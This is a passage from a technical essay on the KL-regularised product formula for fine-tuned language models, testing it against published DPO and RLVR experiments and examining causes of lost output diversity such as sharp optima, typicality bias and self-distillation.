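These calculations take the prompt and the response as given, but in a finished product neither is exactly what the user sees. The developer usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. Both factors in the product formula depend on the full prompt, including the system prompt. Suppose a system prompt asks for brevity, and the reference model gives a one-line answer 60% of the time with it and 5% without it. Someone who measured the reference probability without the system prompt would mistakenly attribute to training a twelvefold increase that the instructions caused.

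Many recent models also write a long passage of reasoning before the answer, and products often hide it or show only a summary. The training formula applies to the reasoning z and the answer y together, so the probability of the visible answer is the sum over every passage of reasoning that could lead to it. If the reward depends only on the answer, the exponential factor is the same for every term in that sum, and the product form still holds, with π_ref(y) also a sum over all reasoning. If the reward also depends on the reasoning, for example through a length penalty, the factor becomes the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's ways of reaching that answer. Two answers that people like equally can then have different factors because one takes longer to derive.

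Measuring the visible answer's probability after a single passage of reasoning is misleading. Suppose the reference model's reasoning arrives at 42 in 20% of attempts and the trained model's in 80%. Once the reasoning ends with "so the answer is 42", both models write 42 with probability 0.99. The log-ratio at that point is zero, although training has made the answer four times as common. A fair measurement has to average over many passages generated by each model, which outsiders can't do when the developer hides the reasoning.

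The effect of sharpening also depends on whether the response includes the reasoning or only the final answer. Suppose A and B in the earlier example are final answers, with three lines of reasoning leading to A and one to B. Squaring the probabilities of complete texts, including the reasoning, gives B a probability of 57%, while squaring the probabilities of the answers alone gives A 69%. A majority vote among many samples is closer to the second method, since it counts answers and ignores how each sample reached them.

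When a model uses a tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, the transcript includes the tool's output, which the model did not write. Zhang shows that the product formula can fail for the whole transcript when that output is random. If a tool succeeds half the time and success earns a reward of 1, the formula at β = 1 gives successful transcripts a probability of 73%. But if the model's only option is to call the tool, training can't change the 50% success rate.

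## Testing the product against real fine-tuned models

Training stops early and often follows a slightly wrong gradient, so only measurement can establish whether a particular model fits the product. But some version of the formula fits every model. If the reward r of each response is defined as β times the log-ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference, then the reference probability times exp(r/β) is exactly the trained model's probability. This holds whether the model was trained to be helpful or to misspell every third word. It requires only that the reference give a nonzero probability to everything the model writes, which every language model does.

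In the three-response example, the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose a trained model gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The log-ratios are −1.10, 0.51 and 1.10, and at β = 1 rewards of 0, 1.61 and 2.20 reproduce the model exactly. But if the rewards used in training were 0, 1 and 2, no single β fits, because β would have to be 0.62 from A to B and 1.70 from B to C. This model is therefore not the product for the reward it was trained on.

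The claim can therefore be tested only if the reward comes from somewhere other than the model's own probabilities, such as the reward model or checker used in training, or fresh human ratings. A DPO model's "implicit reward" can't be used for this test because it is the log-ratio again, so the model fits it perfectly by definition.

### What the formula predicts

Once someone has measured the reward, the formula makes four predictions:

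- Across the responses to one prompt, the log-ratio rises in a straight line with the reward, with a slope of 1/β.
- The slope is the same for every prompt.
- Two responses with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference.
- No response becomes more likely by a factor greater than exp[(highest reward − lowest reward)/β], so anything the reference cannot produce stays absent.

The height of the line differs between prompts because it contains −log Z. If β is also unknown, two responses to one prompt always fit, provided the better one gained more, so a real check needs a third response or a second prompt. Some scatter is likely even after good training because, as Korbak notes, a network may not be able to express the target distribution.

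The fit has to use log-ratios rather than probabilities. Suppose the log-probabilities of a set of long responses have a standard deviation of 100, mostly because the responses differ in length, and the changes from training have a standard deviation of 3. A regression of the trained model's log-probabilities on the reference's would then explain 99.9% of the variance even if the changes had nothing to do with reward. When human ratings are used as the reward, random error in them flattens the fitted line of log-ratios against reward, so its slope comes out below 1/β even for a model that matches its target.

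The GPT-2 Large experiment by Ji and colleagues, described earlier, is close to the full regression. Much of the other evidence covers only one of the predictions, and some of it covers only the direction of the change.

### Predicted and observed rankings

Many preference datasets contain raters' votes on pairs of responses but no rewards. If the votes follow Bradley–Terry, they are enough, because the target odds equal the reference odds times the raters' odds to the power 1/β. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, used this to calculate how often a perfectly trained model would give the preferred response the higher probability. They then measured how often four open models of about 7 billion parameters did so on validation pairs from AlpacaFarm, a framework for research on human feedback. The predictions cover a range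 of values of β:

| Model | Observed | Predicted, lowest | Predicted, median | Predicted, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 67% | 93% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 91% | 99% | 100% |

All four models scored below chance. Preferred responses are usually longer, and every extra token lowers a response's probability. When Chen and colleagues corrected for length, the observed figures rose to 53% or 54%, still at least 19 points below the corrected predictions. Length alone can't explain the gap, because the predictions start from reference probabilities with the same bias against long texts.

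The predictions are probably too high, though. A unanimous vote gives infinite odds, so Chen and colleagues replaced shares of 100% with a share slightly below it. At β = 0.1, a share of 99% can overturn reference log-odds of 46 against the preferred response, while a share of 75% can overturn only 11. A unanimous vote by one or a few raters doesn't justify a share as high as 99%. The reference models for Llama and Gemma also may not be the right ones. Both chat models went through supervised fine-tuning, but the only matching entries in the paper's list of reference models are the pretrained versions. The list does include supervised versions of Zephyr and Tulu, and their gaps are about as wide.

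Chen and colleagues also trained models themselves and tested them on the training pairs, so neither uncertainty about the reference model nor unfamiliar data can explain the results. They applied DPO to GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, using Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. Across 1,000 pairs tracked in a Pythia run, the preferred response's log-ratio generally rose relative to the rejected one's, as the formula requires. But when the validation loss was at its lowest, the trained model correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly.

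Suppose the reference model's log-odds favour the rejected response in a preference pair by c. Chen and colleagues prove that training reverses this ranking only when the pair's DPO loss falls to −log σ(βc). The loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. At β = 0.1, it must fall to 0.31 if c is 10 and to 0.007 if c is 50. The gradient formula in Yang and colleagues' paper helps explain why training rarely gets that far. The weight on a pair's gradient shrinks as its log-ratios separate, and for c = 50 it is 75 times smaller than at the start by the time the two responses are equally likely.

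These results support the reference factor better than the reward factor. Most of the pairs that ended in the right order were ones the reference had already ranked correctly. The reward moved the odds in the right direction but apparently not far enough, although calculating exactly how far they should have moved requires knowing the true split among raters.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the reference factor by multiplying the reference term in the DPO loss by a number γ. They trained Pythia 2.8B at nine settings of γ from 0 to 2. The ideal optimum of this loss is π_ref^γ × exp(r/β), rescaled, so γ = 1 is ordinary DPO and γ = 0 leaves only the preference softmax. While a model stayed near its starting parameters, a GPT-4 judge tended to prefer its responses more often as its rankings improved. As the model moved further from those parameters, its rankings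 kept improving but the judge preferred its responses less often. A model can thus fit the preference factor more closely on rated pairs while writing worse text. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model loses abilities acquired in pretraining, which in the product come from the reference factor.

### Responses with equal rewards

RLVR allows a cleaner test, because a checker's score doesn't depend on which raters took part. If the checker gives only 0 or 1, the log-ratios for one prompt should take just two values, a higher one for correct responses and a lower one for wrong responses. Anyone who has the reference and trained models can check this without knowing β. The average length of correct responses also shouldn't change, since their frequencies relative to one another stay the same.

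*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes a simple experiment of this kind. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to output either 1 or 2 in a specified format. Both numbers earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, so the target keeps the two numbers at the odds they had in the reference model. In a toy simulation in the same paper, training preserved the original 15-to-1 ratio between two equally rewarded options.

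The language model did not preserve it. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which was more likely under the base model, and the others settled on 2. The runs had the same reference and the same rewards, so their targets all had the same odds of 1 against 2. If the reference odds were extremely lopsided, the runs that settled on 1 could have been close to the target, but the runs that settled on 2 were far from it. Otherwise, most or all of the runs missed the target. This is one artificial task with a small model, but it tests the formula directly.

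The penalty was likely too weak to keep the ratio near its reference value. If the reference odds are three to one in favor of 1, and a run has drifted to producing 1 in 99% of its responses, the penalty favors 2 by about 3.5β. At β = 0.01 that is 0.035, while any correctly formatted answer earns a reward of 1. The model also produces a 2 only once in a hundred responses, so training has few chances to correct the drift.

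### One β for every problem

With a checker that gives 0 or 1, training should multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), on every problem. Testing this requires the success rate on each problem before and after training, not just the average. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base model Qwen2.5-32B is correct on 8.2% of attempts at AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and on 25.5% after training with SimpleRL, a recipe that uses GRPO. If the base model had the same chance on all 30 problems, the odds rose by a factor of 3.8 and β would be 0.75. If it always solved two or three problems and never solved the rest, no β could produce the rise.

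A β of 0.75 is also far above the values developers set. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* calls 0.001 commonly used. At that value, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds by e^1000, about 10^434, so the target would solve practically every problem that the reference had a realistic chance of solving. A model trained with such a small penalty that still gets three-quarters of its answers wrong is nowhere near its target. Part of the shortfall on exam problems could come from poor generalisation, since the model was not trained on them, so the fair comparison is on the training problems. Even there, GRPO's scaling of advantages, described earlier, would give each problem a different effective β. A slope fitted to a model like this would mainly measure how far training had moved it, and could be far below 1/β for the β its developers chose.

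### Changes at individual tokens

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compares Llama 2 Chat with the untuned Llama 2 one token at a time. For each token in the chat model's responses, it checks how highly the untuned model ranked that token at the same position. Llama 2 Chat went through both supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward, and RLHF, which does, so this comparison combines the effects of the two stages.

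Meng and colleagues made a similar comparison for two RLVR versions of Qwen2.5-32B, one trained with SimpleRL and the other with DAPO. At each position in the trained models' answers, they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and trained models' next-token distributions, which is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. It is zero when the distributions are identical and at most log 2, about 0.69. Changing the probabilities of two tokens from 50–50 to 90–10 gives 0.10. On AIME 2024, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions with SimpleRL and more than 83% with DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed the predictions at far more positions.

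At positions where the divergence exceeded 0.1, the trained model's top-ranked token usually also ranked high in the base model. It was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time with SimpleRL and more than 80% with DAPO. About 5% of these top-ranked tokens had a base probability below 0.01 with DAPO, and almost none did with SimpleRL.

Sparse changes are compatible with the formula. Under the target distribution, a token's log-ratio is the change it causes in V, the value of the unfinished response, divided by β. A token that doesn't affect the prospects of a correct answer should therefore keep its probability. But sparsity is weak evidence for the formula, because DAPO also produced sparse changes, and it has no KL penalty and so no unique target distribution.

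Meng and colleagues also compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with DAPO on the same data but with different clipping limits. Training with the tighter limit changed fewer positions but changed some of them more, while training with the looser limit promoted unlikely tokens more often. The formula contains no clipping limit, so a model that had reached a unique target would not depend on the limit used in training.

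In their main experiment, they exchanged tokens between the models. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models' predictions differed by more than a threshold, the trained model chose the next token. In the reverse version, the trained model wrote the answer and the base model chose those tokens. These are the AIME 2024 results, counting only exchanges that changed a token:

| Training | Main writer | Tokens changed per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy without exchanges | Accuracy with exchanges |
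|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as more tokens were exchanged, so no single token was decisive. Many of the base model's substitutes looked equally reasonable to a human reader but still lowered the score. This is strong evidence that a small share of the tokens accounts for the accuracy gain. It doesn't establish that training changed those tokens' probabilities by the amount in the formula, because the experiment did not compare their log-ratios with V.

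That comparison would be possible. When β is small and the checker gives 0 or 1, the factor for a token is approximately the base model's success rate after that token divided by its success rate before it. One could estimate both rates by letting the base model finish the answer many times from each point. Suppose the base model solves a problem 8% of the time, but 16% of the time if its answer begins by defining a variable. A model that matched the target would begin that way about twice as often as the base model.

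The token results also don't show that the base model would readily produce the trained model's responses. Suppose 38 tokens in a response each rise in probability from 0.3 to 0.9 and the others stay the same. Each of the 38 was already among the base model's top three choices, but the whole response becomes 3^38, or about 10^18, times more likely.

### Rebuilding a tuned model during decoding

Some methods use the product form without fine-tuning a large model. They divide a small model's token probabilities after fine-tuning by its probabilities before, then multiply the large untuned model's probabilities by this ratio. Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning work this way, and Li and colleagues use the same ratio in the sampling method described earlier.

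A close match between such a combination and a fully tuned large model would not by itself confirm the formula. If the small and large models were the same, the combination would be π_ref × (π/π_ref), which is π, so the match would be perfect for any kind of fine-tuning, including supervised training with no reward. With different models, a close match would show that fine-tuning changes token probabilities similarly in both, but not that the changes follow the reward, which would need to be measured separately.

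### Whether RLVR adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can give a model new abilities, which may seem impossible if training only multiplies probabilities that already exist. Yue and colleagues, who studied the limits of reasoning under RLVR in 2025, are usually cited for the view that it only reweights what the base model could already do. Nvidia's ProRL represents the opposite view, that longer training expands what a model can solve. Meng and colleagues are closer to the first view, but they think the rare cases in which training promotes an unlikely token may matter for performance.

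The formula is compatible with both views, because a sufficiently small β makes reweighting almost unlimited. In an earlier example, the target distribution raised a response's probability from one in a million to 99.8%. If that response were the only correct solution to a problem, a user would call this a new ability, although it is mathematically only a reweighting. In practice, reweighting is limited because training may never sample such a response.

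One way to compare the models is pass@k, the number of problems each solves at least once in k attempts. If the base model is the reference and both models sample at a temperature of 1, the target is at least as likely as the reference to solve each problem, so its pass@k should be at least as high for every k. If the base model overtook the trained one at large k, it would mean that training had lowered the chance of success on some problems. That would count against the product formula, even though it might make RLVR look like mere reweighting.

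The opposite result, in which a trained model solves a problem that the base model failed on all 32 attempts, is also hard to interpret. At the usual 95% confidence level, 32 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 9%. More attempts lower this limit but never bring it to zero. Even if the base model fails a million times, the trained model's success contradicts the formula only if β is too large to allow such a gain.

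### Tests on the leading models

The models in these experiments range from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-32B, and none is a leading commercial model of 2026. Fan reports experiments from September 2026 on Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters, but those experiments compare training methods with one another. Methods with similar learning signals made nearly the same updates as long as the sampled responses covered the target well, but two methods can agree while both are far from the target.

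Outsiders can't run a direct test on a leading model, because developers seldom publish the reference model, the rewards or β. But developers could run the test themselves and release the results without releasing the models. For a few hundred prompts per training round, they would only need to publish the log-ratio and reward of several responses, along with that round's β.

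## Whether the formula explains the loss of diversity

Fine-tuned models usually give less varied answers than their base models. Researchers call this mode collapse because the answers concentrate on one or a few modes, or peaks, of the model's probability distribution. The formula's target distribution may itself be narrow, or the loss of diversity may come from something outside the formula, such as the example responses in supervised fine-tuning or training that doesn't reach that distribution.

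### How much variety disappears, and when

In 2023 Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's answers more alike, both when it answered one prompt repeatedly and when it answered different prompts. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras trace this loss through Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release a copy after every training stage. They generated 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, mathematics and stories. Their main score is the average difference in meaning between two answers to the same prompt, measured with a separate language model, where 0 means all the answers mean the same thing. The base model averaged 0.32, and the two fully tuned models, Think and Instruct, averaged 0.12 and 0.11.

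Think and Instruct went through the same three stages with different data. A third group, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
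| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Think lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, on 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models. The product formula doesn't cover that stage, which has no reward and produces the reference model for the next stage. The formula does cover DPO, which removed 23 of Instruct's remaining 62 points of diversity, more than a third. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so it had no unique target.

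RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence than it looks that reinforcement learning is harmless, because the RL-Zero models changed little from the base model and were therefore likely to keep most of their variety. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they were right on 49% to 61% of single attempts, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

In other measurements, the main loss occurs at different stages. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that DPO reduced variety much more than supervised fine-tuning did, and that RLVR had little effect. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues used a similar score to measure poems by Tülu 3 70B. Each stage roughly halved the score, from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Collapse isn't inevitable either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports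 that some models are more varied than the data they should match, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both too much variety and too little. This makes sense because supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy its examples.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Suppose a reference model gives ten answers equally often and two of them are correct. With a small β, the target keeps only those two, so the chance that two samples agree rises from 10% to 50%, although the two correct answers are still as likely as each other. To separate this effect, Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers alone. The share of the drop that remained was 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% and less than 10% for two programming benchmarks, and 83% for a test of following formatting instructions.

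Much of the narrowing in mathematics therefore happened among correct answers, whose relative odds the formula would leave unchanged if their rewards were equal. But these figures combine the effects of all the training stages, including supervised fine-tuning. The researchers also sampled every model at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, so the scores describe decoded outputs rather than the models' full distributions.

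### When the target itself is narrow

The product form by itself doesn't predict a loss of variety. One way to measure variety is the effective number of responses, which is e raised to the power of the entropy and equals three when three responses are equally likely. In the three-response example, the effective number is 2.45 for the reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For the target, it is 2.98 at β = 1, 2.26 at β = 0.5 and about 1 at β = 0.1. Moderate training (β = 1) increases variety here because the reward favours the rarest response, while stronger training (lower β) makes that response dominate.

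*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, argues that common settings make the target distribution narrow. At β = 0.001, if two responses have equal reference probabilities and rewards that differ by 0.1, the target makes the higher-reward one e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely. Few reward models are accurate enough to justify that preference. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of the same strength gives the same ratio.

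When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β determines which response the target favours. One of the paper's simulations has two modes, with rewards of 0.75 and 1 and reference log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. They are equally likely under the target when

β = (1 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.13

At β = 0.15, the lower-reward mode is 1.3 times as likely as the higher-reward mode. At β = 0.10, the higher-reward mode is 1.8 times as likely as the other, and at β = 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. A larger β keeps both modes but leaves more probability on bad responses. No single value of β is sure to spread probability evenly over the good responses while excluding the rest.

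When two correct answers have equal rewards, the target keeps their reference odds at any β, so lowering β can't make the rarer one more likely relative to the other. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability. A reference model that favours one correct answer by 15 to 1 already fails that test before training, and the target preserves the imbalance without adding to it. The formula therefore explains why RLVR doesn't create variety among correct answers, but not why such variety would decline.

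### Reversing the penalty

Some researchers hoped to preserve variety by using the forward KL divergence, D_KL(π_ref ‖ π), as the penalty. It becomes large when the policy abandons something the reference model often produces. GRPO in its usual form applies roughly this penalty by mistake, and the optimum is the formula given earlier for the swapped penalty. To derive it, drop the terms of the objective that don't involve π, which leaves

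Σ_y π(y) r(y) + β Σ_y π_ref(y) log π(y)

At the optimum, a little extra probability must again be worth the same amount, Λ, on every response. Since the derivative of log π is 1/π, the condition is r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = Λ, which gives

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is greater than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one.

This optimum is less extreme than the product but can still be narrow. Suppose two responses each have a reference probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0.9, and β = 0.001. Solving for Λ gives about 1.0005, so the better response is about 200 times as likely as the other, compared with 10⁴³ times under the product, and the weaker response keeps 0.5% of the probability. Two responses with equal rewards also keep their reference odds under this optimum, because they have the same denominator.

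The forward penalty has a reputation for covering every mode because of how it behaves in a different problem, fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. If a bell curve is fitted to two separate peaks, minimising the forward divergence spreads it across both, whereas minimising the reverse divergence concentrates it on one. If the fitted distribution is flexible enough to match the original exactly, both divergences have the same minimum. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, following the gradient of the forward-penalised objective isn't the same as minimising a forward divergence to any fixed target.

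### Changing the reward to keep every good answer

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), keeps the training algorithm and changes the rewards. It sets a threshold for a good response and picks an anchor z, the good response in the batch with the highest reference probability. Every good response y then receives the reward

r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. When the modified reward for good responses goes into the product formula, π_ref(y) cancels, so they all have the same weight, π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β).

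Suppose two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and both earn a reward of 1. The target then makes the first answer three times as likely as the second, whatever the value of β. At β = 0.1, MARA raises the second reward to 1 + 0.1 × log 3, or about 1.11, and the target makes the two equally likely.

The adjustment may be large for long texts. At β = 0.01, a response with a log-probability 200 below the anchor's gets a bonus of 2, which is more than a checker's entire reward for a correct answer. The reference factor cancels above the threshold, so MARA, like the preference softmax, relies on the checker or reward model to reject gibberish and gives more probability to ideas that can be worded in more ways.

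MARA helped in the experiment described earlier, in which Qwen2.5-3B had to output 1 or 2. Ordinary training nearly always collapsed to one number, while many MARA runs produced both almost equally often and still learned the required format. The second test trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests from real users, with a reward model supplying the scores. RLOO, one of the comparison methods, is a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to GRPO:

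| Training | Reward from a different reward model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

These results are encouraging but modest. The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers, so only the forward version is ahead of RLOO by about two standard errors. Neither version produced more variety of meaning than ordinary training. GRPO and RLOO barely reduced the number of distinct answers, so there was little lost diversity to restore on that measure.

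### Raters who favour typical text

The reward may also contain a preference for what the reference model already finds likely. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and connect it to findings in psychology that people like familiar, easily processed material and tend to judge it more truthful. They write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + ε

where r_true is the response's real quality, α is the strength of the bias and ε is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. In the target formula, the middle term becomes exp[(α/β) log π_ref(y)], which is π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. The noise term is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels, which leaves

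π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

The reference probability now has an exponent above 1. Among responses of equal quality, this sharpens the distribution just as a low temperature applied to whole responses would. At α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, so odds of 3 to 1 under the reference model become about 1,570 to 1.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings, using the difference in the responses' log-likelihoods under a base model to predict which one was rated more helpful. The estimates were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. With all 28,283 pairs and an adjustment for correctness, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and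 0.49.

The appendix shows that the log-likelihoods were averages per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. The average is the total divided by the number of tokens, T, so the exponent for two responses of equal length is 1 + α/(βT). With 200 tokens and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.03 instead of 6.7, and odds of 3 to 1 become only 3.1 to 1. At β = 0.001 it would be 3.85, so the bias could still matter when the penalty is very weak. When responses differ in length, the average isn't a fixed multiple of the total, so the formula has no single exponent. If α were estimated from whole-response probabilities instead, it might even be negative, because raters often prefer longer responses, which are less probable.

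The estimate also uses correctness as a stand-in for quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more helpful and more likely under a base model, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for clearer answers. In four other preference datasets, the chosen response had the higher base-model likelihood 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of them, and most had no separate correctness ratings. These results are good evidence that preferred responses tend to be more typical, but they don't support an exponent of 6.7.

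The derivation assumes that the base model used to measure typicality is also the reference model. If the reference has been through supervised fine-tuning but raters' tastes follow the base model, the target becomes

π_ref(y) π_base(y)^(α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

after rescaling. Base likelihood in the literal sense then appears in the formula, as part of what people prefer.

### Asking for a distribution

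Zhang and colleagues tried to recover the lost variety by changing the prompt. In their method, Verbalized Sampling, they prompt a model for several responses with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical answer to any request, so it answers a request for one joke with the most common joke, but a request for a distribution with a varied list and plausible frequencies.

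After DPO, Tülu 3 70B's poems kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity with this prompt and 23.8% with a direct request. Across creative writing tasks, the prompt increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed the 50 US states with probabilities, its average probabilities over ten trials had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the frequencies of the states' names in a large collection of web text. Direct requests kept producing California and Texas.

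Most of this benefit may come from asking for several answers at once. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the diversity of jokes at 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. Adding probabilities helped more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method performed similarly to, or worse than, a prompt asking for all possible answers. When models gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain prompt and 87.2% with probabilities, while Llama 8B's was 92.4% and 93.8%.

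The recovery shows that the model can still produce varied answers, but it doesn't show what caused the collapse. The product formula applies to each prompt separately, and a request for five jokes has its own reference probabilities and rewards. A model could therefore give similar answers to one prompt and varied answers to another even if its raters had no typicality bias.

### Training a model to imitate itself

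Diversity can also fall without raters or a numerical reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (June 2026) studies a method in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student answers a question, the teacher receives the question and a correct answer, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's.

The paper analyses this with a teacher fixed at the starting policy π_0 and a KL penalty of strength β. The student then minimises

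average over c of D_KL(π ‖ π_0(· | c)) + β D_KL(π ‖ π_0)

The optimal log-probability is a weighted average of the teacher's log-probability and the starting policy's, plus a constant. Rearranged, this gives

π(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp[(average over c of log(π_0(y | c)/π_0(y))) / (1 + β)]

This is still a product, but its second factor measures how much more likely y becomes after the model is shown a correct answer. The factor is therefore larger for responses that resemble the correct answers shown than for others that are equally correct.

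Suppose correct answers A and B have odds of 3 to 1, and the teacher sees A three times as often as B. Seeing A multiplies the odds of A against B by 4, and seeing B divides them by 4. The average change in log-odds is 0.75 log 4 − 0.25 log 4, or log 2. At β = 0 the odds become 6 to 1, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning with equal rewards would target odds of 3 to 1. If the student then becomes the teacher and the demonstrations follow its new odds, a second round brings the odds to about 16 to 1.

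In a simulation with two equally rewarded regions, self-distillation collapsed to the region the starting policy favoured at every β, while GRPO with any positive penalty kept both. On four sets of science questions, the averages were:

| Model | Training | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
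| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation did better than GRPO with one attempt and worse with sixteen. The questions were multiple-choice, though, so some of GRPO's advantage could come from varied guessing. With four options, 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. A task that required finding paths through a graph gives better evidence, because it counts the different paths a model finds. Self-distilled models found the fewest, even when their demonstrations came from other models and were deliberately varied. Those experiments used a teacher that changed during training, so they support the direction the theory predicts but don't test its exact formula.

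### Telling the causes apart

A sharp optimum and biased raters aren't strictly rivals, since typicality bias is one possible source of the reward differences that a small β magnifies. Imperfect training is a separate cause, and these observations would help to distinguish all three:

| What to measure | Sharp optimum | Typicality bias | Imperfect training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds between responses with equal training rewards | Stay at the reference odds | Stay at the reference odds | Can change |
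| Training rewards of equally good responses | Can differ in either direction | Higher for the more typical response | No prediction |
| Results of repeated runs with the same settings | The same | The same | Can differ |

The experiment with 1 and 2 points to imperfect training, because the rewards were equal, there were no raters, and repeated runs settled on different numbers. Raters' taste also can't directly explain Instruct's loss of diversity on GSM8K, where reinforcement learning with a checker removed an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity. That run had no KL penalty, and some of the lost diversity may have been wrong answers. The table doesn't cover Think's large drop during supervised fine-tuning, since that stage has no reward.

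For a model trained with a known reward and penalty, researchers could measure how much each cause contributes. Suppose independent judges rate two responses equally good, and the reference log-odds favour the more typical one by 4. If the reward model scores it 0.2 higher and β is 0.1, the target log-odds are 4 + 0.2/0.1, or 6. If the trained model's log-odds are 9, the reward model's preference accounts for 2 of the 5 added points and imperfect training for the other 3. Repeating this over many pairs would show whether the reward gap grows with typicality, as it should if the bias is present. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety but not rewards, and Zhang and colleagues estimated the bias on HelpSteer but the loss of variety in Tülu 3, so neither study allows this calculation.

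## How human thoughts combine what is likely and what is good

The typicality bias described above mixes how good a response is with how common it is. People mix the two in a similar way when they use the word "normal". Earlier research found that the amount of daily television people consider normal falls between the amount they think is average and the amount they think is ideal. Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) build on this finding in *What Comes to Mind?*, asking whether the same mixture determines which amounts people think of when nobody has given them a goal.

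Their answer is that frequency and goodness multiply. In a longer article of 2020, with Fiery Cushman as a further author, they passed the goodness through a softmax. In the notation used here for language models, the probability that a thing x comes to mind is then

P(x) = Stat(x) exp(G(x)/β) / Z

where Stat(x) is how common x is and G(x) is how good people think it is. This is the target distribution with Stat in place of the reference model and G in place of the reward. The softmax's own denominator cancels here too.

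### First numbers for everyday quantities

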